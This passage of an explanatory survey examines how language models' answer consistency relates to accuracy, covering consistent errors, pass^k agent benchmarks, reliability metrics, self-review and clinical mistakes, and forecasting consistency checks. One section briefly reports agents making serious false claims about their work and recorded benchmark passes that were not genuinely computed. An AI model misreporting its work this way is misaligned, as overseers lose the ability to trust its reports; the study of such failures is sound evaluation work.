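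| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58% | 22% | 14% | 73% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 81% | 15% | 2% | 84% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 18% | 1% | 81% | 5% |

A stable answer from Llama 3.3 70B was more likely to be right than one from Llama 3 8B. But a user who checked only the unstable answers would have found about 39% of the smaller model's errors and 5% of the larger one's. Both results occurred because the larger model made far fewer unstable errors but almost as many stable ones. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for these differences.

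*Too Consistent to Detect* reports the same pattern for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their total. These were not necessarily the same consistent errors that the smaller models made. The larger models may have corrected some of those and consistently repeated other errors that had varied in smaller models.

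The same study tested existing methods for detecting these errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36–0.54 on consistent ones. The low scores on consistent errors follow almost by definition, because entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning. AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary between samples and so look less reliable than a consistent error. Farquhar and colleagues had already warned that semantic entropy is not meant for models that are consistently wrong, for example because they learned a common misconception from their training data.

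Detecting consistent errors requires information beyond the repeated answers. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.75–0.86. Adding a classifier that uses a second model's activations raised this to 0.81–0.93. A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error.

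### How much agreement adds

A model's repeated answers can be more likely to be right than its answers overall on one test but not on another. On MMLU-Redux, Granite 3.1 8B Instruct gave stable answers to 78% of questions, and 73% of those answers were right, compared with 64% of its answers overall. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it gave stable answers to 75% of questions, but only 42% of those answers were right, compared with 43% overall.

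For some weaker models on MedQA, a stable answer was less likely to be right than an average one. At a temperature of 0.7, BioMistral 7B was right on 33% of its answers overall but only 20% of its stable ones. A line that Pinhanez and colleagues fitted to the MedQA results at a temperature of 0.3 implies that stable answers are more accurate than average only for models with an overall accuracy above about 51%. The line is rough, partly because one model's published figures do not add up. Llama 1 7B was the most extreme case and got all its stable answers wrong. Guessing among five options would have got about a fifth of them right, so some of these answers may have been replies that the software couldn't read as a letter.

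How often a repeated answer is right also depends on the subject of the question. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 405B gave the same answer in all five attempts on 96.6% of questions, but was right on only 47.7% of the questions about clinical examination. Unless the questions on which its answer changed were concentrated in that subject, a repeated answer there was about as likely to be wrong as right.

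An answer that nine out of ten runs agree on also does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. In Mehta's results, the share of runs that agreed differed from the probability of being right by an average of 9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 15 to 17 points for the other three models.

On most of these tests, a repeated answer from a reasonably accurate model was more likely to be right than one that changed. The size of this advantage has to be measured for each use. An evaluator can run the model several times on questions with known answers that are about as hard as the real ones, at the temperature that will be used in practice. The accuracy of the repeated answers shows how far to trust them, and its difference from the model's overall accuracy shows how much of that trust is due to the repetition.

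## Agents that repeat the same task

For agents that handle refunds or insurance claims, the usual measure of repeated success is pass^k from *τ-bench*, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed. Agents with almost the same accuracy can have very different pass^k scores.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability*, by researchers at Microsoft and four universities, introduced the benchmark Thinkingbox-Bench. Its tasks are requests such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. A language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions. The agent has to look up records, follow the company's policy and change the right database entries. A program compares the database with the one correct end state and fails the run if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. In 30 of the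 507 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message.

Eighteen models attempted every task 20 times, most of them at a temperature of 1.0. These are the results for nine of them:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20, as published | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 401 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 462 |
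| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 82 | 440 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 25.36% | 102 | 449 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 360 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 476 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 | 453 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 11.75% | 44 | 430 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 15.53% | 70 | 285 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy (pass@1), well within the margin of error. But Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 runs, while Kimi K3 solved only 68. Astra ranks fifth by accuracy and second by the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs (pass^20).

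Kimi K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, more than any other model, while Astra never solved 147. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, Astra solved 64% every time, compared with 14% for Kimi K3. Among the six most accurate models, the ranking by pass^20 is roughly the reverse of the ranking by tasks solved at least once (a rank correlation of −0.71). This trade-off is expected among models of similar accuracy, as with the fixed-error and scattered-error models.

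Kimi K3 would therefore suit a user who can make several attempts and recognise a good one, and Astra would suit a user who gets only one attempt per request. Good attempts are hard to recognise in this kind of work. Across 12 of the models, about 81% of failed runs ended normally after the agent had changed something in the database. Someone who read the conversation and knew only that the agent had acted could easily have mistaken these runs for successes.

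The published pass^20 values use the uncorrected estimate, so they can exceed the share of tasks that a model solved 20 times out of 20. GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the 507 tasks every time, or 8.7%, but its published value is 11.75%. Claude Opus 5's value of 47.53% matches 241 divided by 507, so it seems to come from a stricter formula than the others. The counts in the fourth column allow a fairer comparison between models.

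### Whether more accurate agents repeat their successes

Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between pass@1 and pass^20 is 0.94. Much of this correlation arises because pass^20 cannot exceed pass@1 and the accuracies range from 0.19% to 66.50%, so it is weaker evidence that accuracy and consistency rise together than its size suggests. Among the six most accurate models, where this effect is smaller, the rank correlation is 0.60, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

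The clustering index, ρ, removes most of this effect and can be estimated from the published standard errors of pass@1. Multiplying the squared standard error by the number of tasks gives the variance of the observed success rates. For Astra, this is 507 × 0.0203², or 0.209. The maximum variance at Astra's accuracy is 0.243, so ρ is 0.86, or 0.85 after correcting for having only 20 runs per task. The same calculation gives Kimi K3 a ρ of slightly under 0.5. Two runs of Astra would differ on about 7% of tasks, and two runs of Kimi K3 on about a quarter.

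Claude Opus 5 has a ρ of about 0.82 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 0.73. For 14 other models, the estimates range from 0.31 to 0.58. MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded too rarely for a useful estimate. The correlation between accuracy and ρ across these 17 models is about 0.65, so the more accurate agents tended to have more clustered errors. Without the two models that succeeded on fewer than 6% of runs, the correlation falls to about 0.5 and is no longer statistically significant. The programming results from Zhou and colleagues gave a correlation of about −0.8, so the direction of the relationship seems to depend on the test.

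Some models are far from the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 was 25 points less accurate than Kimi K3, but the number of tasks it solved in every one of 20 runs was slightly higher. The paper gives Opus 4.6 an accuracy of 32%, though its chart of failure rates by business area implies about 38%. Kimi K3 was much more accurate by either figure.

The researchers also trained three smaller models by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for each run that passed all the checks. They used separate tasks for training. The standard errors allow the same estimate of ρ before and after:

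| Model | pass@1 | Estimated ρ | Chance that two runs have different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% → 60.8% | 0.47 → 0.58 | 27% → 20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% → 53.2% | 0.45 → 0.60 | 24% → 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% → 13.3% | 0.31 → 0.52 | 7% → 11% |

Accuracy and ρ rose together in all three models. This is better evidence of a link than a comparison between unrelated models, because each model is compared with the same model before training. The choice of training tasks may explain part of the result. The researchers left out tasks that a model almost always solved or almost always failed, so it trained on the tasks where its results varied most. Qwen3.5-9B had failed nearly every time before training, so its results became less repeatable in the ordinary sense even as ρ rose.

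### Failures that do not come from the model

Faults outside the model can also lower a pass^20 result. The benchmark counts connection errors and other system failures as failed runs, although the software retries some of them. If 1% of runs failed for such reasons, an agent that never made a mistake would score 99% on pass@1 but complete all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks.

The simulated customer also adds variation. It always opens with the same request, but GPT-5.4 mini writes its later replies at a temperature of 0.3, so they differ from run to run. Because the agent sees an identical prompt only at the start, the 20 runs do not strictly measure run-to-run consistency. They are closer to what a company would see when different customers ask for the same thing.

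The simulated customer also sometimes makes unsupported or contradictory claims. Two language models examined 19,390 of its replies in conversations with 15 of the agents and flagged 6.3% for this. The rate was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rates are probably lower. But if the customer invents a fact in some runs and not in others, an agent may look inconsistent for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

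Sediqin and colleagues removed one of these sources of error, faulty infrastructure. They ran five agent configurations five times on each of 108 professional tasks and excluded runs that failed because of exhausted credit, a dead test environment or similar faults. Across the remaining runs, 18–46% of tasks, depending on the agent, still moved between score bands (pass, partial or fail), so faulty infrastructure cannot explain all of the instability.

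These percentages are not comparable with the ρ of 0.78 that the study reports for one agent. A task counts as unstable if even one run landed in a different band, so adding runs can only increase the count.

Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether recorded passes were credible. To qualify, a pass had to be reproducible with the benchmark's own grader and stable, and the agent had to have computed its answer and made no serious false claim about its work. Of 84 recorded passes, 22.6% met all four conditions. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met them, and instability was the main reason for rejecting the rest.

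### Testing the claim that reliability is independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton make the most explicit claim that consistency in agents is independent of raw capability. They make the same claim about robustness, predictability and safety, the other three parts of reliability in their framework, and they measure the four parts with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Each agent attempted each task five times.

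Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability, an average that excludes safety, improved only slightly. On *τ-bench*, reliability improved moderately along with capability. On GAIA, where agents search the open web, reliability hardly improved and was less correlated with accuracy.

Whether this shows independence depends on what the metrics measure. The researchers calculate outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. This average equals 2C − 1, so the lower limit on C means the score cannot fall below (2A − 1)² at accuracy A. That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.81 at 95%.

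An agent with 95% accuracy thus scores at least 0.81 even if its failures fall on different tasks every time. An agent with 60% accuracy would need a ρ of about 0.80 to score as well. Agents that nearly always fail also score high. On Thinkingbox-Bench, MiniMax-M2.5, the least accurate of the 18 agents, succeeded on 0.19% of runs, which guarantees it an outcome consistency of at least 0.99. The estimates would be about 0.86 for Astra and 0.5 for Kimi K3.

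The appendix describes the score as "normalized by the maximum possible variance at a given accuracy level", which would make it much more like ρ. But the formula divides by 0.25, the maximum variance at a success rate of 50%, whatever the agent's accuracy. The description may be left over from an earlier version, since the researchers thank readers in the acknowledgements for finding a mistake in how a preprint calculated outcome consistency. They say that their way of separating reliability from capability is one of several and may not suit every setting, but they do not discuss this minimum.

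Correcting for accuracy takes one step. If S is the published score, then

ρ = 1 − (1 − S) / (4A(1 − A))

An agent with 80% accuracy and a score of 0.68 has a ρ of 0.5. At 90% accuracy, the same score gives a ρ of only 0.11, because 0.68 is close to the lowest score possible at that accuracy.

There is a sign of the same problem on GAIA, where some models had higher outcome consistency on harder tasks. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to consistent failure. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that small models fail the same hard tasks every time, which would also raise their consistency scores.

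Accuracy affects some of the other metrics too. The overall score for predictability is one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always says it is 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. One that always states its true average success rate gets 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%, even though its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail.

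Calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches actual success rates, can also improve just because accuracy rises. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, its calibration error shrinks from 30 points to 5 without any change in how it judges its work. Higher accuracy does not automatically improve discrimination, which measures whether an agent is more confident about its successes than about its failures. In the Princeton results, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and worsened in some of the newest models. Better self-assessment probably explains some of the gain in calibration, and higher accuracy may also explain some of it.

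The robustness metrics divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent therefore gets a perfect score for prompt robustness even if rephrasing the instructions makes it fail some tasks it used to solve, as long as it solves an equal number that it used to fail. The same drop in percentage points also lowers the score less for a more accurate agent. A fall from 90% to 80% gives a score of 0.89, while a fall from 30% to 20% gives 0.67.

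Several of the twelve metrics depend mathematically on accuracy, but this does not refute the finding that reliability has lagged behind. Once accuracy is above 50%, further gains raise the lowest possible outcome consistency and tend to improve the Brier score, so rising accuracy alone should have improved reliability somewhat. Reliability still rose very little, which suggests that better task performance alone does not make agents dependable. Part of the flat trend, however, is due to most models already handling technical faults and changes of data format so well that those two scores had little room to rise.

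The researchers' comparison of two versions of *τ-bench* gives clearer evidence that accuracy and consistency can change separately. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Without those tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents, but consistency did not reliably improve. This makes sense because an agent can fail a task with a wrong answer key on every attempt, which lowers its accuracy but leaves its consistency high. With only 26 tasks remaining, though, small changes in consistency would be hard to detect.

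Agents can also be consistent in one respect and not in another. In the Princeton tests, they chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but carried them out in different orders. On GAIA, they also used widely varying amounts of computation for the same task. An agent could therefore reach the same result each time and still be hard to audit or budget for.

### Where the gains of stronger models come from

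A more accurate agent may solve tasks that a weaker one never could, or it may succeed more often on tasks that the weaker one solved only sometimes. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two kinds of improvement. Their agents had to find the cause of failures in large online services, such as a shop whose checkout stops working because one of its programs has crashed. The test has 90 cases from eight public datasets, and a case counts as correct if the agent's first answer names a true cause.

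The study distinguishes aptitude, the accuracy an agent can reach, from reliability, how much of that accuracy it reproduces from one run to the next. Using a stronger model mainly improved reliability. Letting the model investigate over many steps instead of answering in a single call mainly improved aptitude. More reasoning effort changed accuracy by a few points at most and took up to seven times as long.

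Bi and colleagues based their finding about stronger models on repeated runs of only two models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, with three runs per set-up. An agent that solves a task once in ten attempts can easily fail all three runs, which would make the weaker model's aptitude look too low.

The Thinkingbox results, with 20 runs per task, allow a similar comparison within two model families. Kimi K2.6 succeeded on 37.66% of runs and Kimi K3 on 57.37%. The number of tasks solved at least once rose from 427 to 476, and the number solved in all 20 runs rose from 16 to 68. About three quarters of the gain in accuracy came from a higher success rate on tasks the model solved at least once, and the rest came from an increase in the number of such tasks. The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 divides in almost the same proportions.

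This agrees with Bi and colleagues, but "reliability" here means repeated success, which is closely tied to accuracy. The number of tasks solved in every run was four times as high for Kimi K3 as for its predecessor, but the estimated ρ rose only from about 0.41 to slightly under 0.5. Most of the improvement in pass^20 would be expected from a model that succeeds more often.

GPT-6 Astra is an exception to this pattern. It solved 103 more tasks in all 20 runs than the older GPT-5.4 did, but it was 7 points less accurate because it failed 147 tasks in every run, compared with only 45 for GPT-5.4. This may be because the benchmark accepts only one end state for each task, so an agent that interprets a company's policy in the same unexpected way every time will fail the same task in all 20 runs.

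## Models that agree with themselves and repeat clinical mistakes

Some agents, such as coding agents, review their own work before they hand it over. The review means little if the model writes and judges by different standards, but a model that applies the same standard both times can still miss its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often ten models' judgements agreed with what they had written, and found that the more consistent models repeated more known medical mistakes. This result is weaker than it looks, because it depends on very few models and on a score that a model could raise by habitually answering "yes".

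### How the tests work

In the "none of the above" test, for example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question and then answers its own version. The prompt's example changes "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?", keeps 8, 9 and 10 as options, and adds "None of the above are correct". The model counts as consistent if it picks the added option.

The other eleven tests follow the same pattern. All twelve fall into three families.

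| Family | Tests | Example of what the model writes | What it must do to be consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed multiple-choice questions | 2 | A question to which none of the original options is the answer | Pick "none of the above" |
| Answers with reasons | 4 | A right answer with a wrong explanation | Confirm that the answer is right and the explanation wrong |
| Examples and properties | 6 | An invalid example of "second cousin", such as a woman's aunt | Confirm that the example is invalid |

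The questions came from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, medicine, finance and office work. For each question, the model named the concept it relied on, such as Bayes' rule or a drug interaction. Many of the tests used that concept instead of the question. The tests produced 3,951 results on 491 concepts.

Guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others. Someone who picks at random among five options will choose "none of the above" 20% of the time, but will give the consistent answer to a yes/no question 50% of the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore rescaled each result:

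adjusted consistency = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A score of 0 means no better than guessing, 1 means perfect consistency, and a negative score means worse than guessing. An observed rate of 60% becomes a score of 0.5 on the "none of the above" test but only 0.2 on a yes/no test.

Models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "none of the above" 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 30%. GPT-4o always identified when it had written a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, while GPT-5 did so only 47% of the time. The researchers excluded any multiple-choice question that the model had got wrong in its original form, so these differences are not due to some models having more wrong answers to begin with. The results were fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs agreed with the most common result.

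A low score does not necessarily mean that a model judges badly. If GPT-5.2 rewrites a question and accidentally leaves one of the original options correct, it will count as inconsistent for choosing the right answer. The researchers checked whether a sample of outputs followed the formatting instructions, but deliberately did not check whether the rewriting had worked.

### The link with clinical mistakes

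The medical mistakes come from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). One language model played a patient and another a doctor, and other models identified the doctor's mistakes and turned each into a single patient message. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these and confirmed 215, including a few duplicates. The tested model replies once to each message, and a language model judges whether the reply contains the original mistake.

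In one case, a patient with heart disease described tightness in the chest and asked whether it was "really anxiety". The reply stated that the symptoms fit anxiety and listed warning signs that would need urgent care. This counted as a mistake because someone with heart disease and chest tightness needs urgent safety instructions straight away.

Mancoridis and Hitzig chose 49 medical concepts, such as "seizure management" and "bleeding risk", from the labels attached to the mistakes. For each of 440 pairs of a model and a concept, they calculated the share of the relevant mistakes that the model repeated. If a mistake had three labels, a third of it counted towards each. They also calculated the model's adjusted consistency on the concept and its accuracy on MedQA questions about it.

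They then fitted a fractional logit model, a regression for outcomes that are shares between 0 and 1. The odds of repeating a mistake rose with consistency when MedQA accuracy was held constant (coefficient 1.116) and fell with accuracy when consistency was held constant (−1.732).

In Proniakin and colleagues' results, the models in the consistency study failed about 70% of the clinical items on average. From that starting point, a rise of 0.2 in consistency, about one standard deviation, would raise the share of repeated mistakes to about 74%. A rise of ten percentage points in MedQA accuracy would lower it from 70% to about 66%.

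Consistency therefore helped predict the clinical mistakes in a way that MedQA accuracy did not, and more consistent models tended to make more of them, the opposite of what most users would expect. The study compared existing models, which differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

MedQA is also a weak control for medical skill. The models averaged 90% on it, which leaves little room to distinguish a good model from a better one. On the clinical items, the same models ranged from 13% correct for Mistral Large to 53% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o, an older model that did very well on several consistency tests, got only 15%. Some of the apparent effect of consistency may come from differences in clinical skill that MedQA misses because it is too easy.

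### How few models the result depends on

The 440 pairs contain much less information than 440 independent observations would, because results for the same model tend to be similar. How certain the result looks depends on whether the analysis accounts for that similarity.

| Analysis | Coefficient for consistency | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for similar results within a concept | 1.116 | 0.224 | below 0.000001 |
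| Allowing for similar results within a concept and within a model | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| The same, without the "Correct for Incomplete Reason" test | 0.617 | 0.521 | 0.236 |
| Comparing each model only with itself | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

The p-value of 0.036 is the fairer one for the main result, but it is probably still too low because it relies on an approximation that works well when there are many models. The usual correction for a small number of models gives about 0.07.

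The clinical analysis may have included only nine models. One appendix gives the number as ten, but according to another, the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro because Google had withdrawn access to it. Nine models and 49 concepts make 441 possible pairs, one more than the 440 analyzed.

With so few models, each one can strongly affect the pattern, and some do not fit it. GPT-5.2 was more consistent than Mistral Large on five of the six tests with examples and properties, yet it got the most clinical items right and Mistral Large got the fewest. Those consistency scores come from the general questions, so the two models may compare differently on medical concepts.

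The choice of clinical items could also have affected the comparison. Proniakin and colleagues kept only the items on which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, and they acknowledge that this may explain Gemini's low score of 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the more consistent models on the tests with reasons, so this may have strengthened the association. However, GPT-5 still had the second-highest score, even though its failures were also used to select the items.

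The last row of the table comes from an analysis with model fixed effects, which give each model its own baseline. This tests whether a model repeats more mistakes on the concepts where it is more consistent than usual. The coefficient falls to nearly zero, so the association comes from differences between models. A hospital therefore could not use these scores to find out which medical topics a given model is likely to get wrong.

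However, the data are too noisy to rule out a link within models, where the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. The published spread of the scores implies that each model took each test only once per concept, so a consistency score for one concept is based on at most twelve results. If those results were independent and every pair had the same chance of passing each test, the scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, close to the actual 0.21. Most of the variation between pairs could therefore be chance, which would hide a real association. The clinical data are also sparse, with 63% of the pairs based on the equivalent of two mistakes or fewer.

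### The test that matters most

Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different test each time. In eleven of these analyses, the coefficient stayed between 0.93 and 1.30, although the p-value rose slightly above 0.05 in three of them. Leaving out "Correct for Incomplete Reason" reduced the coefficient by 45%, and it was no longer statistically significant.

In this test, the model gives a correct answer with reasoning that lacks a necessary step, then has to say whether the reasoning is incomplete. In the prompt's example, 11 is chosen as the prime number from a list because it is "the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3", which does not prove that it is prime. Models did slightly worse than guessing on average. Their scores varied more than on most tests, which gives this test more influence on the result.

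The researchers compare it with mistakes in triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In the heart-disease case, the reply was broadly sensible but left out something essential. The comparison doesn't explain the result. A model scores well on this test by noticing a gap in its reasoning, which should help it avoid leaving things out, yet including the test strengthens the link between consistency and clinical mistakes.

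One possible explanation is that some models follow the instruction to leave out a step more faithfully than others. A model that gives nearly complete reasoning anyway, and then correctly says that nothing important is missing, gets a low consistency score. If such models also give patients fuller advice, they would look both less consistent and safer. Human reviewers could check this by judging whether the reasoning was incomplete.

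### Models that tend to say "yes"

A habit of answering "yes" is another possible explanation. In all ten yes/no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer, even when the model has deliberately written an invalid example, because it is then asked whether the example is invalid. A model that said "yes" every time and guessed on the two multiple-choice tests would get an adjusted consistency of 0.83, above the average of 0.66 in the clinical analysis. The correction for chance does not prevent this, because it assumes that a model that is guessing says "yes" half the time.

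Mancoridis and Hitzig call this tendency endorsement bias and say more work is needed to separate it from consistency. It differs from a tendency to approve of one's own work. A model that approved of everything it wrote would pass the five yes/no tests where its output was meant to be good and fail the five where it was meant to be flawed, so its adjusted scores on the ten tests would average zero.

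There is strong evidence that models approve too much. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback, 83.8%. An agent whose model judges this way will miss most of its errors when it reviews its own work.

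The evidence that models prefer the word "yes" is weaker. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a neutral choice between two options and then as yes/no questions. In English, all five models chose the option corresponding to "no" 31% to 203% more often when asked in the yes/no form. When the question became "Do you disagree...?", four of the five still said "no" more often, even though "no" now meant the opposite. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

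GPT-4o leaned towards "no" in English, so a general preference for "yes" probably doesn't explain its high consistency. But Braun tested only legal texts, and a model may behave differently when it judges its own output.

A preference for "yes" also doesn't directly explain the clinical mistakes. The models replied to each patient once and never reviewed their replies, so they had no chance to approve a mistake. The preference could still matter if the same models also tend to accept a patient's explanation, as with the patient who asked about anxiety. The study did not test this.

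The simplest remedy is to word some checks so that the consistent answer is "no", as Li and colleagues did in 2023. An evaluator could ask a model for an invalid example and then, in half the trials, ask whether the example is valid. Repeating the clinical analysis with reworded checks would show whether the association still holds.

No such replication seems to have appeared since the study came out in June 2026, although its code and data are public. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to bring what they write and what they accept closer together, and this also improved what the models wrote. Their result suggests that greater generator-evaluator consistency does not have to come with more mistakes. It does not contradict the clinical association, since a change made by training one model can differ from a pattern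 across several models.

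## Consistency where no answer key exists

In the clinical study, medical experts could say which replies were mistakes. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2040, and people may never agree on whether insects are conscious. A model's answers to such questions can still contradict each other, so researchers have tried using consistency in place of accuracy, both to test models and to train them. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but finding none is little evidence that the answers are right. Training a model to give consistent answers often makes it more accurate at first, but accuracy can collapse if the training goes on too long.

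### Mistakes that show without an answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for models' mistakes in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They chose groups of inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a model's outputs break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

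The chess programs were not language models, but they played better than any human, so people could not easily judge their individual decisions. When a program plays the move it considers best, its estimate of the result should hardly change. In one position from a master-level game, Leela Chess Zero gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the recommended move shifted the estimate by more than 0.5 in only 0.03% of 400,000 positions.

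Language models contradicted themselves far more often when they made forecasts. A world record can only improve or stay the same, yet GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's totals were off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of cases, and GPT-4's in 10.9%. GPT-4 improved much less on tests of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. It strongly violated the rule in 58.8% of those tests, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

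In the legal test, GPT-3.5 Turbo read a short description of a suspect and decided whether to grant bail. It refused bail to a 23-year-old man charged with child negligence when he had one prior conviction, but granted it when he had two. Its decisions were inconsistent in this way for 78 of 1,560 suspects, or 5%. Fluri and colleagues warn that the model's more consistent decisions are not necessarily correct in law, since applying a simple rule to a few facts will rarely produce contradictions.

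### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and the model's cannot both be right. Lowering each by 0.1 reduces the total squared error whether or not the event happens.

| Forecasts for the event and its negation | Total squared error if the event happens | Total squared error if it does not |
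|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The total falls by 0.02 in both cases. In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each lowers the total squared error by d²/2. So when forecasts are inconsistent, we can tell that some of their error is avoidable even before we know the outcome.

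In this example, though, the avoidable part is only 3–6% of the total. The guarantee also applies only to the two forecasts together. If the event happens, the correction raises the squared error of the forecast for the event from 0.09 to 0.16, but lowers the error of the forecast for the negation by more.

Consistent forecasts can be much less accurate than inconsistent ones. Suppose a type of event happens one time in 20. A model that always gives the event a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 is consistent, but its squared error, summed over the two forecasts, averages 1.54. A model that always gives them 0.1 and 0.8 is inconsistent, because the probabilities don't add up to 1, but its error averages only 0.12.

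### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Models that contradict themselves less could still be better forecasters in practice. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this on events that happened after the models' training data ended but whose outcomes they knew. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, to answer these with and without step-by-step reasoning.

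Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could make from it. Imagine that the model buys and sells contracts that pay $1 if a statement comes true, at prices equal to its probabilities. If it gives an event 0.7 and its negation 0.5, a trader can sell it both contracts for $1.20 and will later have to pay out exactly $1. In practice the prices would move as the trader sold more, so the researchers assume a standard rule for adjusting them and calculate the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For a probability p for a statement and q for its negation, this is

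V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 give a V of about 0.043. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.01, the threshold at which a model fails the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their V is 0.057 because the same error raises V more when a forecast is near 0 or 1.

The researchers applied ten rules and compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The second column, which is not from the paper, shows whether a model could pass by answering 50% to every question.

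| Rule | Does always answering 50% pass? | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
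| P(A or B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten together | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

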